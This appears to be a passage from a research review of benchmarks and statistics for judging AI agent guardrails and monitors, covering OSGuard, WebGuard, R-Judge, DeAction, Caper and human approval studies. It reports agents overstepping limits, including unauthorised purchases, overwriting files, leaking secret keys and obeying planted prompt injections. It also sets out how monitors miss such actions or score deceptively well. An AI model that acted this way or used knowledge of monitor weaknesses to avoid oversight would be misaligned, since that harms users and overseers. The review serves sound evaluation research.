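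Tests also differ in the answers they allow. Many accept only "safe" or "unsafe", while OSGuard has "allowed", "unrelated" and "unsafe". *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) grades actions on websites by their consequences: SAFE for trivial effects, LOW for minor and reversible ones, and HIGH for significant or irreversible ones. Its guardrail sees the web page and the action but not the user's request, so clicking "Pay" on a supplier's $1,200 invoice is HIGH even if the user asked for it. In OSGuard, the same requested click would be "allowed". A good WebGuard score shows that a guardrail recognises consequential actions, but somebody else still has to decide which of them should go ahead.

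| Test | What the overseer sees | When it judges | Answers | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Record of a whole run | After the run | Safe, unsafe | Annotators |
| WebGuard | Web page, action | Before the action | Safe, low, high | Annotators |
| MisActBench | Instruction, history, screen, action | Before the action | Aligned, misaligned | Annotators |
| OSGuard, 324 single actions | Instruction, screen, action | Before the action | Allowed, unrelated, unsafe | Annotators |
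| OSGuard, 45 full tasks | Instruction, screen, action | Before each action | Allowed, unrelated, unsafe | Programs that check the state |

Matching a verdict to a label is simple when each action has its own label. In a longer run, researchers must also decide when an objection counts as timely. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks each unsafe run with its first hazard step, the earliest action that would cause a concrete harm if it ran. Suppose an agent opens a payment form, types in a fraudster's account number and then confirms. The first hazard step is the confirmation, so an overseer that objects to the account number is one step early. Strict scoring would count this as a false alarm, even though the warning would have prevented the theft. If the evidence doesn't clearly show where the harm began, *DreamGuard* leaves the run out of its timing scores.

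Annotators agree more on some questions than on others. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In MisActBench, where annotators judged whether an action served the user's task, kappa was 0.84. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), where reviewers judged how risky 125 agent actions were, it was 0.52. Judgments of risk depend on how much risk a person tolerates, so a guardrail could disagree with those labels without being wrong.

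### OSGuard's single actions

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan collected most of OSGuard's 324 actions by interrupting an agent partway through an ordinary OSWorld task. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then invented a different task and proposed an action to begin it. Gemini had to invent an ordinary task in 112 cases and a plausible-looking task with a subtle risk in 105. Another 49 actions came from normal OSWorld runs. The remaining 58 came from runs in which the researchers had added a hazard to the environment, such as an existing file that the agent might overwrite.

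The table shows how often each guardrail agreed with the human annotators.

| Guardrail | Correct label, all 324 | Correct on allow or block, all 324 | Correct label, 58 hazard actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | 92% | 50.0% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | 79% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 81% | 43.1% |
| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 81% | 46.5% |

The figures in the second column are calculated from the published precision and recall. There, a verdict counts as correct if the guardrail rightly allowed or blocked the action, whatever reason it gave.

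Annotators allowed 31 of the 58 hazard actions, so a guardrail that approved everything would score 53%. Only GPT 5.1 scored higher, by two actions.

The published figures imply that Gemini labelled all 112 ordinary proposals "unrelated" and all 105 risky ones "unsafe", although annotators had given a different label to 19 of the ordinary proposals and 17 of the risky ones. Its verdicts therefore matched the instructions used to write the proposals. Gemini had also written the proposals, which may have made the risky ones easier for it to identify than risky proposals written by another model.

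The same figures imply that Gemini allowed 52 of the 58 hazard actions. It blocked three of the 27 that annotators would have blocked and three of the 31 that they would have allowed. It labeled only one of the 21 unsafe actions "unsafe". Missing information can't explain this, because the annotators saw only what the guardrail saw. The overall accuracy of 79.9% therefore comes almost entirely from actions that were normal steps or plainly belonged to some other task.

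### OSGuard's full tasks

Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan built the 45 full tasks, whose labels come from state checks, from 40 OSWorld tasks that their agent could already complete. They kept the instructions and changed the surroundings. In one task, the user wants a presentation saved to the desktop as "pre.pptx", but a different file with that name is already there. In another, the agent has to upload a project's changes, and the project folder now contains a file with a secret key. In a third, the user asks for the location of "secret.docx", and the program checks the file's last access time to see whether the agent opened it.

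The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the tasks alone and then with Gemini as its guardrail.

| Outcome | Agent alone | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 (62.2%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Completed with harm | 17 (37.8%) | 15 (33.3%) |
| Stopped after repeated refusals | None | 2 (4.4%) |

The guardrail changed only three runs. It turned one harmful run into a safe success, stopped another harmful run, and stopped a safe one. This is about what one would expect from a guardrail that approved 52 of 58 actions from the same kind of task.

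Two fewer harmful runs out of 45 is too small a change to show that the guardrail works, because an agent may finish the same task differently on a second attempt even without a guardrail. If chance were the only cause, two changed outcomes would go in the same direction half the time. Meeting the usual 5% standard of statistical significance would take at least six changes, all in the same direction, which would require about 135 tasks at a rate of two changes per 45.

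With so small a sample, a moderate benefit is also possible. A rough 95% interval for the change in harmful completions runs from a rise of 2 percentage points to a fall of 10. But the result does rule out the guardrail preventing most of these harms.

### One guardrail on two testbeds

DeAction, the guardrail that Ning and colleagues built, works in two stages. A quick check approves actions that are clearly part of the task. Everything else goes to a slower analysis, which looks for planted instructions, works out what the action means, predicts its outcome and compares that outcome with the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, DeAction scored 84% on MisActBench and 58% on OSGuard.

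MisActBench has 2,264 labelled actions, of which 1,000 are misaligned. A misaligned action follows somebody else's instructions, causes unauthorised harm or has nothing to do with the task. MisActBench scores all three as the same answer, so DeAction gets full credit for stopping a misaligned action even if it gives the wrong reason. On OSGuard, DeAction often labels unsafe actions "unrelated", which lowers its score. The two results are much closer if any block counts as a flag.

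| DeAction with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MisActBench | OSGuard, any block counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 81% |
| Sensitivity | 74% | 79% |
| Specificity | 92% | 90% |

Most of the 26-point drop therefore comes from the extra label. DeAction was about as good at stopping the right actions in both tests, but it would be a poor choice for a company that wants to let an agent retry after an irrelevant click and call in a person after an unsafe one.

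Accuracy also doesn't show whether an overseer tends to miss misaligned actions or flag aligned ones. Ning and colleagues tested another method, InferAct, with the same Claude model. It flagged 96% of the misaligned actions, but its precision of 48% implies that it also flagged about 81% of the aligned ones.

A guardrail's score also depends on the mix of harms in the test. In MisActBench, 56% of the misaligned actions follow malicious instructions planted on the screen, and those were the easiest for DeAction to detect. When Ning and colleagues ran DeAction alongside three live agents, the success rate of planted attacks fell from 60% to 6%, from 42% to 4% and from 32% to 2%. Success on ordinary OSWorld tasks hardly fell for one agent and rose for the other two. A guardrail can detect a planted instruction by its suspicious text, but there is no such text when a file happens to have the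 same name as the user's presentation. A guardrail can therefore do very well against attacks and still offer little protection against ordinary mistakes.

Scores for the agents themselves vary in a similar way. Li and colleagues, who surveyed agent-safety benchmarks, ran 12 models on four of them and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, which is no better than chance.

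### Recorded runs and web pages

R-Judge contains 569 records of finished runs, mostly from earlier tests with simulated tools. Annotators labeled 52.7% of the records unsafe. Yuan and colleagues ranked 11 models by F1 score, and GPT-4o came first with 74.45%. Random guessing scored 51%, and they concluded that no other model clearly beat it.

Random guessing is a generous baseline, however. A model that called every record unsafe would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 52.7%, so its score would be:

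F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 69%

GPT-4o beat this by about five points, and the other ten models fell below it. GPT-4o's mistakes varied with the type of risk. In records with planted attacks, it caught 91.5% of the unsafe runs but passed only 42% of the safe ones. Where there was no attacker, it caught 72% of the unsafe runs and passed 89% of the safe ones.

Scores on R-Judge rose quickly. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reached 96.1% accuracy with a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash by giving it worked examples of similar runs. These examples, with their correct labels, come from roughly a tenth of R-Judge itself, so some of the improvement may come from learning the annotators' conventions, which would help less with records from elsewhere.

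Luo and colleagues also built ASSEBench, a larger set of 2,293 records, of which 817 concern attacks and 1,476 concern harm that arises without an attack. The second group also has strict and lenient labels, which treat ambiguous cases differently, so cautious and permissive overseers can each be scored against a suitable standard. *DRAFT* (2026) lists GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on ASSEBench as 79.7% alone and 89.1% with the worked examples.

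These figures don't show how well a model would do as a guardrail, because a finished record contains the tool's response and often shows the damage. Some newer tests cut the record off before the proposed call runs. In TS-Bench, which *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside R-Judge, the model sees the available tools, the history so far and a single proposed call, and has to judge whether running that call would be risky.

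WebGuard also tests foresight, using 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Annotators explored each site for up to an hour and recorded what its buttons and forms would do. To avoid causing harm, they carried out an action only if they couldn't determine its risk any other way. Many labels are therefore people's informed predictions, and a model that disagrees with one could occasionally be right.

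Without extra training, the best model, GPT-4o, graded 57.5% of actions correctly on average. Training on the other part of the collection raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it caught from 20% to 76%. The trained model did worse on social and entertainment sites, which its training data left out, catching 67% of the HIGH actions there. The models tested without extra training are now old, and newer ones may well have more knowledge of websites.

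One model wrongly graded a click on "Checkout" as HIGH, although the button didn't place an order on that site. Others gave the same grade to a page midway through a passport application, although nothing would happen until the agent pressed "Submit". The models based these grades on the page's wording or subject, without evidence of what the click would change. A simulated shop could settle such cases by carrying out the click and checking whether it placed an order.

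### When a score is circular

An overseer can get a perfect score by checking the same fact that defines the label. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example using 280 cases from AgentDojo's simulated office. The agent faced no attack in 40 cases, read a planted instruction but didn't follow it in 99, and read and followed one in 141. A case counted as unsafe if the agent's first tool call named a tool on the attack's list of unsafe tools. For instance, if the planted instruction was to email someone, the case was unsafe if the agent's first call was to the email tool.

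Sinha scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random unsafe case as more dangerous than a random safe one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A rule that compared the tool call with a list of unsafe tools scored 1.000, while a monitor that searched the visible text for suspicious words scored 0.500.

Sinha calls the perfect score "definitional rather than predictive". The rule would do worse in a company where agents also send legitimate emails, because neither the rule nor the label depends on who receives the message or what it contains. The other score shows that one list of keywords could not separate the cases, not that reading transcripts is useless.

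Circularity is harder to spot in a larger testbed. If the same team writes a guardrail's rules and the consequence checks, both may use the same list of forbidden account numbers. The guardrail will catch every payment to those accounts, and the checks won't detect any harmful payments it misses. It would help to have a different team write the checks, and to base them on effects, such as money reaching someone who wasn't owed any.

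Sinha also shows how a monitor can earn credit for noticing an attack without predicting whether the agent will obey it. One monitor worked from automatically generated descriptions of the agent's internal activity. Before the agent acted, it flagged the following cases:

| Case | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Attack, agent obeyed | 136 of 141 |
| Attack, agent did not obey | 94 of 99 |
| No attack | 1 of 40 |

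The monitor's specificity is 32% when the middle row is included. Without that row it would be 98%, and with a sensitivity of 96% the monitor would appear excellent. Some operators would still want to know about every attack, but the warnings are almost no help in identifying which agents are about to do harm.

The remedy is to compare only cases that contain an attack, both in training and in scoring. Sinha trained new monitors this way. The best one that read the model's internal activity scored 0.853 and a simple classifier of the visible text scored 0.855, so access to the internals gave no advantage on this measure.

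### Letting the overseer see the effect

Most of the guardrails so far had to predict what an action would do. Wu and colleagues show why that can be impossible. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project folder. In one workspace it deletes only temporary files, while in another it deletes the program's source code.

Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind and gave each a safe twin with the same request and command, except that the command runs harmless code. An overseer that reads only the command can't tell the twins apart, so whenever it blocks a dangerous command, it also blocks the safe twin, which counts as a false alarm. Its sensitivity therefore equals its false alarm rate, however good its judgement.

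The researchers' own system, Caper, gives the overseer a short report of the command's actual effects: which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it tried to open. Harm occurred in 8 of the 102 dangerous tasks (7.8%) with Caper, and in 35.3 to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked one of the 102 safe twins. On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 programming tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2% with the other systems.

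In the tasks with twins, the harm was always a deleted or overwritten file, and the report of effects lists exactly those changes. That made the overseer's job easy, but the score isn't circular in Sinha's sense, because the overseer still had to decide whether the user wanted the file gone, and it could have the same report in real use.

The approach works only for effects that the system can undo. A company can't send a payment to see the result and then undo it. Caper switches off outside network access while it tries a command, so the overseer sees attempted connections but not their consequences. Predicting effects with a model would avoid this limit, but Wu and colleagues found that predictions reduced only harm, while observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms.

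### People as overseers

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how well 113 people, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through the same simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

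Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra actions (their sensitivity on the assigned task) and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones (their specificity). They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Actions are labeled as mistakes based on the task rather than their effects, so some of the labels are debatable. One extra action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved it. Leaving it out raises their sensitivity from 60% to 68%. Buying the lounge pass was a clearer mistake because nobody had offered the money for it, yet about a third of the group approved it. The money wasn't real, however, and people might be more careful with their own.

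Real approval prompts may be harder to judge than Yan's, which described each action in plain language. Zhong and colleagues link 31 of their 290 reports of file misuse to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts in its coding tool, Claude Code. That figure alone doesn't measure how often users are wrong, because most of the requests may be harmless. The tool's automated alternative to asking users missed 17% of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

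In a second group of Yan's participants, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to a person. It passed all seven extra actions to the person and only three of the 11 necessary ones, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 73%. But people approved 46% of those extra actions, so the model and the person together blocked just 54%.

A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the extra actions, a higher rate than either of the other groups. Their rules and decisions together blocked 40% of the extra actions.

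## How label errors and rare harms change an overseer's score

Every score so far was calculated as if the testbed's labels were correct, but some are wrong. Checks miss harms or flag harmless changes, and the language models in EnvSimBench mispredicted most of the calls that changed anything. Even with perfect labels, test scores can mislead because harmful actions are common in testbeds and presumably rare in ordinary work. An overseer whose alarms are mostly right in a test may therefore raise mostly false ones in use.

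### A good overseer with imperfect labels

Let *p* be the base rate, *a* the chance that a harmful action is labeled "harmful", and *b* the chance that a harmless action is labeled "harmless". *Se* and *Sp* are the overseer's true sensitivity and specificity. Assume for now that errors are independent, meaning that among harmful actions, and likewise among harmless ones, the overseer is equally likely to err whether the label is right or wrong.

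The actions labelled harmful then come from two groups. A share *p·a* of all actions is harmful and has the right label, and the overseer flags a fraction *Se* of these. A share (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) is harmless but has the wrong label, and the overseer flags only 1 − *Sp* of those. Dividing the flagged actions by all the actions labelled harmful gives:

measured sensitivity = [*p·a·Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *Sp*)] / [*p·a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

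Suppose an overseer judges 4,000 actions, of which 10% are harmful. The labels and the overseer are each right about 90% of the harmful actions and 95% of the harmless ones.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmful and flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful (400) | 360 | 324 |
| Truly harmless (3,600) | 180 | 9 |
| Total | 540 | 333 |

The measured sensitivity is 333/540, or 62%, although the overseer catches 90% of the harmful actions. The measured figure is lower because of the 180 harmless actions mislabeled as harmful. The overseer correctly let 171 of them pass, but each counts as a missed harm.

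Harms that the labels miss distort measured sensitivity much less than false harms do. If *b* were 100%, measured sensitivity would be 90% whatever *a* was. If *a* were 100% and *b* stayed at 95%, it would be 64%. A testbed for measuring sensitivity therefore needs above all to avoid false harms, such as a second transfer that an emulator invents. This holds only if the missed harms are a random selection. If a check misses the subtle ones, the remaining cases are easier and the overseer scores too high.

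The label errors also limit even a perfect overseer to a score of 67% here, so its ten-point lead over the 90% overseer shrinks to five points. They also make the score depend on the base rate, which sensitivity normally does not. The 90% overseer would score 86% if half of the actions were harmful and 18% if one in a hundred were. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) found the same dependence in simulations.

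### Shared mistakes

A classifier's errors often aren't independent of the errors in the labels. Foody's main example has 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The classifier is right 80% of the time, and the labels used to test it are right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the classifier appears to find 50% of the positive cases. If the classifier also errs on every case the labels get wrong, it appears to find 94%.

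An overseer can get a perfect score if it shares all of the emulator's errors. Suppose one model serves as both, and it wrongly predicts that the bank will refuse any transfer to a new payee. When an agent attempts a fraudulent transfer to a new payee, the emulator writes a refusal, so the testbed labels the action harmless. The overseer predicts the same refusal and approves the transfer. If every error coincides in this way, the overseer flags exactly the 540 actions labelled harmful. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 100%, though it misses 40 harmful actions and flags 180 harmless ones.

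In most cases, the overseer's errors will be partly correlated with the label errors. The table shows how the same overseer would score at different correlations, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

| Error correlation | Measured sensitivity (true value 90%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.56 | 83% |
| 0.74 | 90% |
| 1 | 100% |

At 0.74 the two distortions cancel out, and the score is right by accident.

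The correlation of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. The three models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation may differ when models judge agents' actions. Still, frontier models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from one provider, so using an overseer and an emulator from different companies is weak protection against shared errors.

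Pairing a frontier model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so labeling with them would replace shared errors with many independent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when one model's answers are treated as the truth for judging others, weaker models score too high, especially if they come from the same provider as the judge, and stronger models score too low. An overseer that is more accurate than the labels also scores too low. The problem may grow, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

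### Correcting for known error rates

If researchers know how often the labels err, they can work backwards. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If *m* is the share of actions labelled harmful, the true share is:

*p* = (*m* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

In the example, *m* is 13.5% and the formula returns the true 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model judges. It estimates *a* and *b* from a calibration set of cases with both a human label and the judge's verdict. In one of its examples, about 200 such cases give a 95% confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval calculated this way contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies.

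The correction matters most when the measured rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether two reviewers made the same criticism. The judge has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction lowers a measured rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves one of 20% almost unchanged.

Correcting an overseer's sensitivity takes a related formula, which Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested on simulated and clinical data. Let *N* be the number of actions, *L* the number labelled harmful, *F* the number the overseer flags, and *H* the number it flags despite a "harmless" label. Then:

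*Se* = (*F·b* − *H*) / (*L* − *N*(1 − *b*))

With *N* = 4,000, *L* = 540, *F* = 540 and *H* = 207, this gives 306/340, or 90%. In one of the clinical datasets, the correction raised the sensitivity of a cell test for precancerous changes from 65% to 89%.

However, a small error in *b* greatly changes the calculated sensitivity. If the researchers in the example believed that *b* was 96% instead of 95%, they would calculate a sensitivity of 82%, and at 94% they would get slightly more than 100%. Estimating *b* to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless actions with verified labels.

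Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the method can give impossible values when fewer than 10% of cases are positive, and that it fails when the errors are correlated. In the example, a correlation of only 0.2 produces a "corrected" sensitivity of 102%. A sensitivity above 100% is clearly wrong, but for a weaker overseer the wrong value could fall below 100% and look plausible.

The Rogan–Gladen formula has similar limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue where specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The formula also cannot help when an automated check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a check that passed all of 100 conversations with a food-ordering agent, although people confirmed 23 defects in them.

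Error rates measured on one agent's actions may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the LLM judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. A testbed that compares overseers across several agents should measure its label errors separately for each agent.

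### Estimating error rates from agreement

Latent-class models estimate error rates without verified labels by treating the truth as a hidden variable and inferring it from how several judges agree. Three judges who each say "harmful" or "harmless" can produce eight patterns of verdicts. The shares of these patterns add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent measurements. The model also has seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. If the judges err independently and do better than chance, the measurements determine the unknowns. Roughly, a judge who often disagrees with both of the others is probably the least accurate.

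If two judges share a misconception, the calculation may attribute the error to the third, who was right. Adding terms for shared errors creates more unknowns than the eight patterns of verdicts can determine, as *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that language models' errors can be dependent in any way, so the models' agreement alone cannot determine their error rates. Outside calibration then gives a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

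Medical researchers have had more success where they knew which tests were likely to err together. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* evaluates models of five tests for campylobacter infection, using 623 patient samples. The model that fitted best allowed for shared errors among three tests of a similar type. Overseer testbeds might similarly combine a programmed check, a model that reads transcripts and a person, since these use different evidence. Ten language models would add less information than ten independent judges. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their ten judges, with an average error correlation of 0.21, provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

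### Checking a random subset

A sturdier method is to establish the truth for a random subset of actions, for example by running them in the real software instead of the emulator. Prediction-powered inference combines these verified labels with the cheap labels for all the actions:

estimate = average cheap label + average of (true label − cheap label) in the subset

To estimate sensitivity, researchers correct the share of actions that are both harmful and flagged, then divide it by the corrected share that are harmful. According to the cheap labels in the example, 8.3% of actions are harmful and flagged, and 13.5% are harmful. A typical random subset would show that the first figure is 0.7 points too low and the second 3.5 points too high. The corrected sensitivity is 9.0/10.0, or 90%. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten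 and Williamson, 2026) gives the corresponding theory for sensitivity and specificity.

This method works even if the overseer and the labels make the same errors. If they shared every error, the first share would be 13.5% according to the original labels, the correction from the subset would subtract 4.5 points, and the result would again be 90%. The method does assume that the subset is random and its labels are true, so people who verify labels should not see the original label first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it.

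Statisticians disagree about which correction suits language-model judges. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen estimates. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it stays valid when the calibration cases have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. A testbed's designers can usually avoid that difference by drawing the calibration cases from the actions they are scoring, which favours prediction-powered inference.

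The main drawback is the number of checks required. A random subset of 400 actions contains about 40 harmful ones at a base rate of 10%, but only about four at 1%. Researchers can check more of the actions that the overseer flagged or the testbed labelled harmful, as long as they record each action's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for the number of verified labels a study needs, which falls as the unverified labels become more accurate.

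### When harm is rare

Suppose now that every label is correct. The overseer's precision still depends on the base rate:

precision = *p·Se* / [*p·Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)]

The table applies this to a million actions and the same overseer, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Base rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
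| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |

In the last row there are about 556 false alarms for each harmful action caught. Yan's participants took eight seconds per decision, and at that pace a reviewer would spend 74 minutes on false alarms for each harmful action caught. That may be worth it to stop a million-dollar theft, but hardly to stop a $25 purchase.

Published tests rarely show how a detector's precision changes when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of systems that detect compromised or abnormal agent behaviour. In test sets that included both normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the cases, and no evaluation varied that share. The paper also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that asks a language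 model whether each step serves a goal the user didn't set. On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 flagged 90% of the hijacked runs and 17% of the ordinary ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision, the share of flagged runs that were hijacked, would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of the hijacked runs and 4% of the ordinary ones, so its precision at the same hijacking rate would be 32%.

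Specificity matters most when harm is rare. If 1 in 10,000 actions is harmful, an overseer that catches 90% of harmful actions needs a specificity of about 99.991% for half of its alarms to be right. To demonstrate that specificity with 95% confidence, it would have to judge about 33,000 harmless actions without a false alarm.

Specificity also depends on which harmless actions the test includes. One of Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of deliberately difficult ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only difficult ones. A report of precision should therefore describe the harmless sessions as well as state the base rate.

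### How many harmful cases a test needs

Only harmful actions provide information about sensitivity. With *n* independent harmful cases, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*n*) on either side of the estimate. For an overseer that catches 90%, the requirements are:

| Margin of error | Harmful cases | Actions needed if 1 in 100 is harmful | Actions needed if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
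|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 35 | 3,500 | 350,000 |
| ±5 points | 140 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| ±3 points | 380 | 38,000 | 3.8 million |
| ±1 point | 3,500 | 350,000 | 35 million |

About 140 harmful cases is a sensible minimum for estimating the catch rate of a single overseer that catches 90% of harms, with a margin of error of five points. An overseer that catches only half of the harms needs about 380 for the same margin. Distinguishing an overseer that catches 90% from one that catches 85% takes nearly 700 cases for each if they judge different actions, and usually fewer if they judge the same ones. Very small samples give imprecise estimates. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues studied, the automated check caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22%, with an interval from 6 to 55%.

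Researchers can create harmful cases in a testbed instead of waiting for them to turn up among a million ordinary actions. They can measure sensitivity on those cases and specificity on a large set of ordinary actions, then calculate precision from both measurements and a realistic base rate.

Variants of one scenario count for less than the same number of separate scenarios. FinVault's 856 attacks, for example, come in groups of eight on the same weakness. If an overseer's results on attempts at the same weakness have a correlation of *r*, the number of independent cases they are worth is:

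856 / (1 + 7*r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the 856 cases are equivalent to about 190 independent ones, which gives a margin of error of about four points around 90%. Treating all 856 as independent would understate the margin as two points.

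## Real-world effects that the simulation leaves out

Running a sample of actions in real software can correct an emulator's mistakes, but it can't reveal harm that happens outside the software. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe, a real mail program and a simulated one would both store the message, but neither would record a fire the heater later caused.

The fire is an unmodelled effect, a real consequence that the testbed's state cannot represent. Let *w* be everything that happens after an action and *g*(*w*) the part that the testbed stores. A consequence check reads only *g*(*w*). If the customer ignores the email in outcome *w*₁ and relies on it in outcome *w*₂, the stored state is the same:

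*g*(*w*₁) = *g*(*w*₂)

Every possible check then gives the two outcomes the same label, even if the stored state is exact and the check has no bugs.

Designers leave out many of these effects on purpose. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) notes that every person in AppWorld is simulated and no message or payment reaches a real service. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevent real side effects by giving agents imitation tools with no link to live systems. Because a test email never reaches real customers, the simulation also leaves out their reactions.

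### An email, a payment and a software release

The table gives an invented example of each.

| Action | What the testbed records | What happens in the world |
|---|---|---|
| An email tells 300 customers that a recall doesn't cover their heater, although it does | The text, the recipients and the time | Some customers keep using the heater, and one has a fire |
| A payment of $48,000 settles a new foreign supplier's invoice | The right amount to the right payee | The bank suspects fraud and freezes the account, so Friday's wages fail |
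| A new version of a free code library changes how one function works | One new version, with all tests passed | Other firms' systems install it overnight, and a clinic's booking system stops working |

The harm from the email depends on whether people read it, believe it and act on it. Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that deleting it later may not help, because readers can remember what it said. The simulation's state sometimes contains a clue to possible harm. Setia and colleagues sketch a case in which an agent sends a slide deck to an internal group that includes an outside address. A program can find the address, but not what the outsider does with the deck.

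The payment and the release cause damage through other organisations' systems. A bank has good reason to keep its fraud rules secret, so a testbed's designers can't simply copy them. The clinic may never have dealt with the firm that published the library. Zhu and Cai (2026) stress in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that an agent can affect people and institutions that never delegated anything to it. They argue that those affected need their own ways to learn of a problem, contest it and seek a remedy.

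An agent's action can also create a legal duty. New laws require Australian firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If an agent's mistake lets an intruder in, the firm breaks the law if it misses that deadline. A testbed records the faulty setting but leaves out the deadline unless its designers add one.

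Lost trust is harder to store, because a company's database has no record of how much its customers trust it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench. This benchmark scores an agent by comparing the final database with the expected one. The participants also rated the service, including whether they would use the agent again. The database score had little relation to their ratings, so an agent that leaves every record correct may still lose the firm customers.

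Some harms arise only when many agents act. If one firm's agent withdraws a deposit after a rumour about a bank, the effect on the bank is negligible, but if ten thousand agents built on the same model react to that rumour within an hour, the bank may run short of cash. A testbed with one agent and no market would label each withdrawal harmless. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by Australia's government, of the risks when agents from different organisations interact, including agents belonging to unknown outside parties.

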